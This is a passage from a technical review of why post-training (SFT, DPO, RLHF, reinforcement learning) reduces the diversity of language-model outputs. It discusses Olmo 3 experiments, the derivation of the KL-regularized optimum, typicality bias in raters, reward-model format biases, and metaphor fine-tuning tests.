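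The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model. Instruct's diversity therefore first fell to 38% of the base level, then rose to 62% with SFT on the more mixed examples, and dropped to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. In one way this strengthens the case that the data affects diversity, since the same algorithm lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. But the second round of SFT also taught a collapsed model to stop reasoning aloud, and that change might make its answers more varied regardless of the number of teachers.

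The preference data also differed. Instruct's set was larger and included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on answers from two teachers and one on answers from ten. Karouzos and colleagues did not run this test, and they say only that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data.

All 13 models come from one family and have 7 billion parameters, and the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. To check the effect of temperature, they also ran the base model at a temperature of 1. Its semantic diversity was 11% lower on average at 0.6 than at 1, which is small compared with a loss of 62%. However, the run at 1 used a top-p of 0.7, which reduces variety, so the check probably understates the effect of temperature. It also doesn't show how much the assistants'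 answers would vary at a higher temperature, because it covered only the base model.

Think and Instruct finished only four points apart after very different losses of diversity along the way. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. They suspect that keeping the final level higher would take a different training objective.

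RL-Zero avoided the fall, which shows that rewarding a model for checkable answers doesn't have to reduce its diversity. Diversity varied somewhat with the type of reward. A version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. But the RL-Zero models had learned much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school word problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A language model acting as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. A model that still writes stories much like the base model's can be expected to have kept its variety.

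### The same one-sided data through three algorithms

In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues controlled the data directly. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They ran SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

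All three algorithms pushed the models towards the favoured side. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to work and family, two subjects absent from the training data, and to answers in the models' own words. One-sided data can thus collapse a model's default answers with any of the three algorithms. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability more after the same number of steps. The three algorithms cannot be ranked from this experiment, because there is no common scale for how strongly each one pushes a model.

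Dierking and colleagues also asked why models stopped following instructions to take the other side. A model might recognize the answer that fits the other view but not give it, or it might no longer recognize which answer fits. When they tested recognition separately, models that failed to follow the instruction usually also failed to recognize the matching answer. They then briefly trained the collapsed Llama models further, only on recognizing which answer expressed which view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks, because the two kinds of prompt are worded alike. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the original training made the other view hard to elicit but did not erase it.

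Fine-tuning data can also increase diversity. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers from the population whose variety the models were supposed to match. With more of this data, the models' rate of repetition moved closer to the population's. If SFT always reduced diversity, more of it should have widened the gap wherever a model already repeated itself more than the population did.

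### Answers without the visible reasoning

Think and Instruct differ in format as well as data, since only Think reasons before it answers. The format may explain some of Think's uniformity if a long chain of reasoning leads to the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's reply, so that the model answered directly.

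Switching the reasoning off lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on school word problems and by 32 on one set of programming tasks, but diversity mostly stayed the same. The researchers conclude that training built the collapse into the model's weights, and that users can't undo it this way.

Without the reasoning, diversity rose considerably on all three summarization tasks, so their claim that it recovered in no case goes too far. It doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN and Daily Mail news summaries, against the base model's 0.279. But the summaries were also much worse. A judge preferred Think's news summaries to the reference ones only 50% of the time, down from 98%, so the added diversity may come mostly from differing flaws. Their conclusion does hold for the other 12 tasks, where average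 diversity was 0.118 with or without the reasoning. The test covers only final answers, and different chains of reasoning can lead to the same text.

### Lost errors and lost answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of varied wrong answers. To separate this from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with that of the correct ones on six tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, if diversity falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded.

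The share that persisted was 83% on the checkable instructions of IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the short programming tasks of MBPP, and below 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The base model seldom wrote a working program for HumanEval, so most of its variety there was among failed programs. The exact shares are uncertain because the averages reported for the base model and Think imply about 65% for MBPP rather than 38%, though the order of the tasks stays the same.

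Even the narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by drawing many answers and keeping the most frequent. With 16 draws, voting raised the base model's score on school word problems from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra, both Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics were right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On questions built around common misconceptions, voting instead lowered Think's score from 8.6% to 6.9%, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

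Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, finding that preference-tuned models produce more useful variety than SFT or base models. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with versions that other developers had post-trained. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 programming prompts. The prompts described only the input, such as a list of four numbers, and left open what the program should do with it. The researchers ran every program on test inputs and counted the different behaviours among those that worked.

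Shypula and colleagues counted the different behaviours among working programs and found that models trained with reinforcement learning produced far more per attempt than SFT models, although DPO models showed no reliable advantage on code. Among working programs only, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. For example, suppose that in 32 attempts each, an SFT model writes 16 working programs with 14 different behaviours, and a preference-tuned model writes 28 with 20. The preference-tuned model has the higher score per attempt (20/32 = 0.63 against 14/32 = 0.44), but a smaller share of its working programs are distinct (71% against 88%).

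The first comparison holds the number of attempts fixed, and the second holds the quality of the answers fixed. The first matters to a developer who will generate 32 programs and throw away the broken ones. The second is needed to tell whether training has shrunk the range of good answers. Karouzos and colleagues also compare correct answers this way, and on this comparison the two studies agree, although they measure different kinds of diversity. A HumanEval problem specifies what the program must do, so all correct solutions behave alike and Shypula and colleagues would count them as one. Karouzos and colleagues found differences in how the code for those solutions is written.

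For stories, the claim that preference tuning adds variety is weaker. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and scored a pair as

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

The score multiplies the two stories' quality ratings together, then by one minus their similarity. Two poor stories with quality 0.4 and similarity 0.2 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.13. Two good stories with quality 0.8 and similarity 0.6 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.26, although they are much more alike. Before the researchers multiplied by quality, the preference-tuned models' stories were clearly less varied than the SFT models' by the judge's ratings. The researchers did not separately compare good stories with good stories, so the preference-tuned models' advantage depends on how heavily one weighs quality against difference.

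### Stories that people began

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what fiction loses at each training stage. They collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that writing workshop participants wrote from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) each write five continuations from every point. They compared these continuations with the rest of the original story.

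To follow a story's themes, the researchers computed an embedding of each sentence, measured the jump in meaning from one sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their mean. This ratio is higher for a story that dwells on one thing for a while and then changes abruptly than for one that advances in equal steps. For the *New Yorker* stories, the human continuations averaged 0.105, the base model's 0.096, the SFT model's 0.089, and those of the last two stages 0.081. The final model's average jump was as large as the human writers', but its jumps varied less in size.

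A classifier also labelled the emotion in each sentence. It classed about 20% of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Surprise and curiosity fell from 33% in the base model to 13% in the final model, compared with 21% in the human text. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human text. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT.

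The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. The SFT model's style varied 0.84 times as much as the human writers', and the models from the last two stages varied about half as much. The final model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing stories from *The New Yorker* or from StoryStar. *New Yorker* fiction lost the most of its own style because it began farthest from the model's.

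Li and colleagues consider the objection that post-training may simply improve the writing, as a good editor does by removing excess and making the style consistent. They reply that the final model overshoots, ending farther from human writers on emotion than the base model was, but their percentages don't support this. On conflict, the base model is 27 points above the human level and the final model is 12.5 points below it. On surprise and curiosity, the base model is 12 points from the human level and the final model is 8. On neutral sentences, both are 16 points away. Their other reply is better: professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, and the final model departs most from those stories. No readers judged the continuations, so whether they feel flat is still unknown.

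In three other model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3), emotion was also muted and themes evened out, but style changed less consistently. Li and colleagues compared only the base and final models in these families, so the results do not show which stage caused the changes.

### Why studies blame different stages

Where a study starts measuring diversity affects which stage it can attribute the loss to. Kirk and colleagues could not tell how much diversity SFT had already removed. They found that RLHF narrowed summaries but not answers to general instructions. For summaries, they did SFT on about 120,000 human-written examples, while for instructions they used existing models whose SFT answers all came from one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They suspect that their metrics explain the difference, but SFT on one model's answers may also have left RLHF with little diversity to remove,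 as seems to have happened with Think and DPO.

The task and how it is scored also matter. Dang and colleagues studied reasoning and measured diversity through its effect on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. During SFT, single-attempt success rose while pass@k fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. The Olmo 3 results partly fit this pattern. After SFT, Think solved 76% of algebra problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 56%, but within 16 attempts the more varied Instruct solved 83% and Think 79%. Both still did better than the base model, which solved 76% within 16 attempts. Pass@16 would therefore show no damage from SFT on these problems, even though measuring the distance between answers would show a collapse.

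Even for fiction by Olmo models, the stage at which diversity falls most depends on the set-up. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for stories, SFT removed about half of the semantic diversity among answers to the same prompt, and DPO removed less than a tenth. Li and colleagues found that differences in style among five continuations of the same opening fell by only 17% at SFT, but were down to about 40% of the base level after DPO. The opening made up at least 40% of each story and had already settled the characters and setting, which may have left SFT less to narrow. Across different stories, however, style lost most of its variance at SFT. Li and colleagues also switched at that stage from giving the model a bare text to giving it an instruction in a chat template, so some of the fall may come from the prompt.

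## How training on preferences concentrates probability on few answers

Most theories of diversity collapse are about preference optimization, even though SFT removed more variety from Olmo 3. The objective in preference optimization has an exact solution, so researchers can calculate what a perfectly trained model would write and check whether its output would still be varied.

### The objective and its optimum

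Let x be a request and y a complete answer to it. The reference model gives the answer probability π_ref(y|x), the model in training gives it π(y|x), and r(x,y) is its reward. RLHF maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β, a positive number, sets the cost of departing from the reference model.

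To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). Substituting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

Training cannot change the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a request, so the optimum is

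π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, uses the rearranged formula to express the reward in terms of the model itself. A rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels and developers can fit the model directly to the choices. The formula's implications for RLHF therefore also apply to DPO, to the extent that training reaches the optimum.

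Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β)

The exponential is 1 when both answers earn the same reward, so their odds are the same as in the reference model. If the storyteller's four topics all earn the same reward, their shares stay at 40% sea voyages, 30% murders, 20% family quarrels and 10% talking foxes, whatever the value of β.

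When β is small, a small difference in reward can greatly change the probabilities of answers. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵ ≈ 148. If murder stories score 0.1 above the others, their share rises from 30% to 98%, and the effective number of topics falls from 3.6 to 1.1. Yet a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters prefer the murder story. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models usually rely on and in which a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). At β = 0.1, the same gap would raise the share of murder stories only to 54%.

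### The argument that collapse is built in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from these odds that the objective itself causes the lack of diversity. If they are right, better data and better optimization would not help, because a model that optimized the objective perfectly would still concentrate on a few answers. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. With verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1, a correct answer that the reference model seldom gives stays just as rare relative to the common correct ones, even if β is lowered.

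*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, so does the optimum. The proof is correct, but an answer with odds of one to e¹⁰⁰ will never turn up in a sample, so the guarantee does little to prevent collapse in practice when β is small.

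When answers have equal rewards, it is less clear that diversity collapses. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse if all high-reward answers have a high probability. The optimum can fall short of this because it preserves the starting model's imbalance among equally rewarded answers, but it loses no variety among those answers compared with that model.

Their own experiment shows more collapse than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. But if the base model had chosen 1 in 70% of its valid answers, for example, the optimum would keep that share at 70%. Something in the training process must have amplified the base model's preference.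 The model may first produce more 1s, so that training reinforces 1 more often and the next batch contains even more of them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward. According to the paper, the KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing its cause, and holds it back only if developers tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one.

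### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy of their own, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is even. In each batch of answers, the training program picks out those whose reward reaches a threshold. Among these it takes the answer z that is most probable under the reference model, and then gives every good answer y the reward

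r(x,z) + β [ln π_ref(z|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. Inserting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y|x), so all good answers end up equally probable. The necessary changes are tiny. For the storyteller at β = 0.02, with the sea voyage as z, a bonus of 0.006 for murders, 0.014 for family quarrels and 0.028 for foxes gives each topic a 25% share.

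With MARA, many runs on the number task ended with nearly equal numbers of 1s and 2s. Results were mixed on creative requests, for which the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and compared MARA with RLOO, an ordinary algorithm. One count of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after RLOO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the form of the KL penalty. Only the rise to 4.62 is much larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.25. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with RLOO and to 0.186 or 0.193 with MARA, so MARA preserved it no better than RLOO did.

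This may be because the formula gives equal probability to each text that passes the threshold, rather than to each idea. If a thousand wordings of one joke pass and only ten wordings of another do, the first joke is a hundred times as probable as the second. This problem does not arise on the number task, because each idea there has essentially one wording.

### Preference collapse

A model can also lack diversity by failing to reflect disagreement among raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the share of a model's answers that take each side with the share of people who prefer that side. If 51% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂ and there is no KL penalty, the optimal model always answers y₁. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model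 is evenly split, the result is the desired 51% and 49%. If it favours y₂ by 99 to 1, however, the trained model still answers y₂ about 99% of the time, even though most raters prefer y₁.

A smaller β gives the raters more influence but exaggerates their preferences. At β = 0.02, with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model produces the 51% majority's answer 88% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference virtually disappears. The bias persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, whereas earlier explanations attributed it to reward models too crude to represent varied preferences.

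To see whether the extreme case occurs in practice, the researchers drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional token lowers a text's probability.

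This is weak evidence that minority opinions vanish. A model can recommend coffee in thousands of different wordings, and the probability that it recommends coffee is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. It might therefore recommend coffee and tea equally often even though one particular wording for tea is a million times less probable than one particular wording for coffee.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which matches the raters' shares regardless of the reference model's probabilities. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, this raised perplexity to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the typical probability per token, and a value this high indicates gibberish. The method failed because nearly all possible token sequences are meaningless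 and the reward model had not learned to give them low scores. The researchers therefore applied the entropy bonus only to texts that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the mismatch between the model and the raters' preferences, as represented by the reward model, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

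As the gibberish shows, developers can't simply drop the reference model, because it keeps the trained model writing natural language. Several proposals keep a penalty but change its form. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual KL divergence that could preserve success over many attempts in RLVR. Xiao and colleagues prove that a broad family of such alternatives still passes on the reference model's imbalance. The two results are compatible, since a model can solve more problems in 16 attempts without matching anyone's preferences. The *SAGE* method (ICML 2026) instead changes what the penalty pulls the model towards, to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible.

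### The typicality argument

So far the gaps in reward could favour any answer, including a rare one. *Verbalized Sampling* gives a reason why they should consistently favour common answers. Its argument has four premises:

1. When answers are equally good, human raters prefer the one that is more familiar and predictable.
2. The probability that a base model gives a text is a fair measure of how familiar the text is.
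3. Many requests, especially creative ones, have many equally good answers.
4. Training reaches the optimum of its objective.

Research in psychology supports the premise about raters. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater with these habits who compares two good jokes will tend to prefer the more conventional one.

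The paper writes the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α ln π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. (A further term that depends only on the request cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into a power of π_ref, because exp[(α/β) ln π_ref] = π_ref^(α/β). There is already one factor of π_ref in the formula, so

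π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

Suppose α is twice β, so that γ = 3. Cubing the storyteller's shares gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The effective number of topics falls from 3.6 to about 2.4. The share of stories about talking foxes falls from 10% to 1%, although no rater considers them worse than the others.

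### The test on human ratings

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used the difference within each pair to predict, with a logistic regression, which answer raters found more helpful.

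The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being the more helpful one, or about a 59% chance. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

α is clearly positive, but typicality may not be the only reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and if clearer writing is also more predictable, α partly reflects quality. Length may also raise α, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. A longer answer can therefore be more predictable per token on average, and raters may prefer it for its length. The regression on the matched pairs includes no term for length or for these differences in quality.

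The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and measured how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. These pairs are not matched for quality, so the result would also appear if good answers were more probable than bad ones. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgements, so that dataset is poor evidence about human psychology.

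Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether models also favour predictable text when they judge short stories. They used two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Each copy compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, and the researchers estimated how predictability affected its choices, with length held fixed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than its base model did. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but an increase of more than about 2.7 points on an average pair is unlikely.

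The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 implies a lean of nearly 6 points towards the more predictable answer when two answers differ by 0.4 nats per token (the natural-log unit of predictability), roughly the average difference among the stories that OLMo-2 judged. OLMo-2's judge after DPO leaned towards predictable stories by about 2.6 points in total, and Zephyr's leaned the other way. If preference data taught models a strong preference for typical text, we would expect judges trained on such data to show it. However, these judges are not reward models, and their choices don't directly measure what human raters prefer.

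### Why the fitted α does not give γ

The estimate α = 0.57 gives a meaningful value of γ = 1 + α/β only for a training run with a known β and the same reward scale. At β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, which would raise the storyteller's share of sea voyages from 40% to 87%. At β = 0.02, it would be 29.5. If developers double all rewards and leave β alone, they also double α, so an estimate from helpfulness ratings does not apply to a reward model on a different scale.

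The unit of likelihood matters even more. The regression used the average log-probability per token, but the theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a difference in the average is 200 times as large in the sum, so the coefficient on the sum is 0.57/200 ≈ 0.003. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then only 1.03, which would hardly change the storyteller's shares, but at β = 0.001 it would be almost 4. The HelpSteer test thus supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size, which could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

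The derivation also uses π_ref for two different models. A base model's probabilities represent the familiarity that raters respond to, while the KL penalty is usually measured against the SFT model. If the two models are written separately, the optimum among equally good answers is proportional to π_SFT · π_base^(α/β), which is sharper than π_SFT only if the models broadly agree. Suppose that SFT had reversed the storyteller's shares to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, while the base model's remained 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With α equal to β, the result would be 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, so the bias towards typical text would have made the stories more varied.

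### A rare name and an early loss

The name "Elias" seems a poor example of familiar text. It is rare in both novels and web fiction, so a preference for common text would be unlikely to produce it.

A name's frequency in a corpus differs from its probability given the prompt. Most fiction on the web is not an answer to "Write a story", and a name that is rare overall could still be the most likely one in a short, polished story of the kind the prompt suggests. Its lead would not need to be large. If the reference model chose Elias 4% of the time and 48 other names 2% each, sharpening with an exponent of 3 would raise Elias to 14%. But if another name were ahead of Elias, sharpening would widen that name's lead. The typicality argument therefore requires Elias to be among the most likely names before preference training, which frequencies in novels or web text can't establish.

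He may owe that position to SFT, since the aligned models that wrote many of the examples could have passed on their favourite names.

The same reply applies to a broader objection, that much of the variety is gone before a model sees any preference data. On the Think route of Olmo 3, nearly all of the loss came at SFT. Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern when they had each version of their models write stories and measured the stories' surprisal under the other family's base model. Zephyr's stories had 24.9% lower surprisal per token than its base model's after SFT, and 24.0% lower after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. If preference training pulled writing towards text that base models rate as likely, the stories should have become more predictable at DPO, but they became slightly less predictable.

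For all ten prompts, though, each family's own fully trained model assigned higher probability to the DPO stories than to the SFT stories. Part of this difference comes from a style that chatbots share, since the other family's trained model assigned higher probability to largely the same stories, but part is specific to the family. This fits better with the idea that DPO reinforces patterns learned in post-training than with the idea that it returns a model to the most common text in its original training.

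Preference training may also cause some of the diversity loss seen at SFT, if it had already narrowed the models that wrote the SFT examples. This is hard to test without those models' training data. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiment, however, RLHF reduced variety after SFT on human-written examples, so preference training can narrow a model even when aligned models didn't write its SFT examples. The experiment did not test whether typicality was the cause.

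Typicality also cannot explain collapse where there are no raters. A program that checks whether a number is 1 or 2 does not favor familiar answers, so α is zero and γ is 1, yet nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs collapsed. Training can also miss the optimum that the formula assumes, in either direction. Those runs went past it, whereas developers often stop preference training early, which leaves the model less concentrated than the formula implies. Xiao and colleagues mention that OpenAI appears to stop early and note that doing so reduces the bias without removing it.

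### Format and length

If many answers are nearly equal in quality, any consistent preference can decide between them, and reward models have several preferences that are easier to measure than the one for typicality. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed one kind of formatting at a time from answers that contained it and had models choose the better version, using 200 pairs per format. A judge that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and three reward models chose the formatted version, in percent.

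| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove other biases. Its preference for bold text weakened, but its preference for lists grew.

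Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 72,000 pairs, after removing every example that contained a list, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that favoured lists (0.7% of the data) raised this to 77.5%. When they used their reward models to choose the training pairs for DPO, Llama-3-8B's answers contained more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data.

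Human raters share some of these preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared preference models' choices with people's. The preference models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's only about 15% of the time on structure, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The reward models favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did.

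In the data used to train those reward models, when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. If structure were the only difference between two answers, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the structured answer by about 600. Real answers differ in other ways too, and training may stop well before the optimum, but the calculation shows how a two-to-one preference among raters could lead a model to use the same format almost every time.

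Reward models can favour either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school word problems, pairing a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer that was either concise (about 170 words) or wordy (about 480). An older model was better at picking the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. The researchers also found that reward models favour or penalize text that resembles the style of particular language models.

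For diversity, the consistency of a bias matters more than its direction. A reward model that always prefers short answers narrows the range of lengths just as one that always prefers long answers does. Unlike typicality, such biases need not favour what the reference model already writes most. Hamilton and Mimno guess that alignment favours harmless characters, and such a bias could produce a lighthouse keeper even if lighthouse keepers are rare in print. One could test this guess by having a reward model score pairs of stories that differ only in the character's name and profession, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested bold text.

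## Whether the narrowing is already present in base models

In several model families, much of the variety is gone before preference training begins. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) either created the narrowing or exposed tendencies learned in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that pretraining teaches a model to converge on a few answers, and that alignment reveals and amplifies this convergence. If they are right, more varied post-training data may do little to prevent it.

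### Similarity after SFT

They started with 100 of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had collected. For each request they drew 50 answers from every post-training stage of four models, and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs. (Tülu 3 is a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1.)

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
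| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Similarity is high from the start, and the requests with the most uniform answers after SFT are nearly the same ones after DPO and RLVR. But when Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers with different ideas, from the same collection of requests, the pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72. Tülu 3 8B's score of 0.706 after SFT is therefore no higher than expected for answers that share only a request. In the Tülu models, most of the rise above that baseline occurs at DPO. Only the OLMo models are well above it after SFT.

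The comparison also includes no base models, so it cannot show whether SFT creates the convergence or reveals one already present in the base models. To find out, Fortier and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on metaphors

Researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, plus 30 metaphors that Claude wrote in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models tend to choose for them.

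The tuned model still favoured certain images, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common image accounted for 39% of the 100 metaphors on a topic. The fine-tuning data contained no metaphors about these topics, so the preferences probably came from pretraining. Claude's 30 examples may also have influenced them, because even three examples in a prompt can change which images a base model produces.

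The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic, with the same instruction used in the test. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image ("thief", for time), that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. An example that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning" had no visible effect, and neither did the other four food metaphors. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

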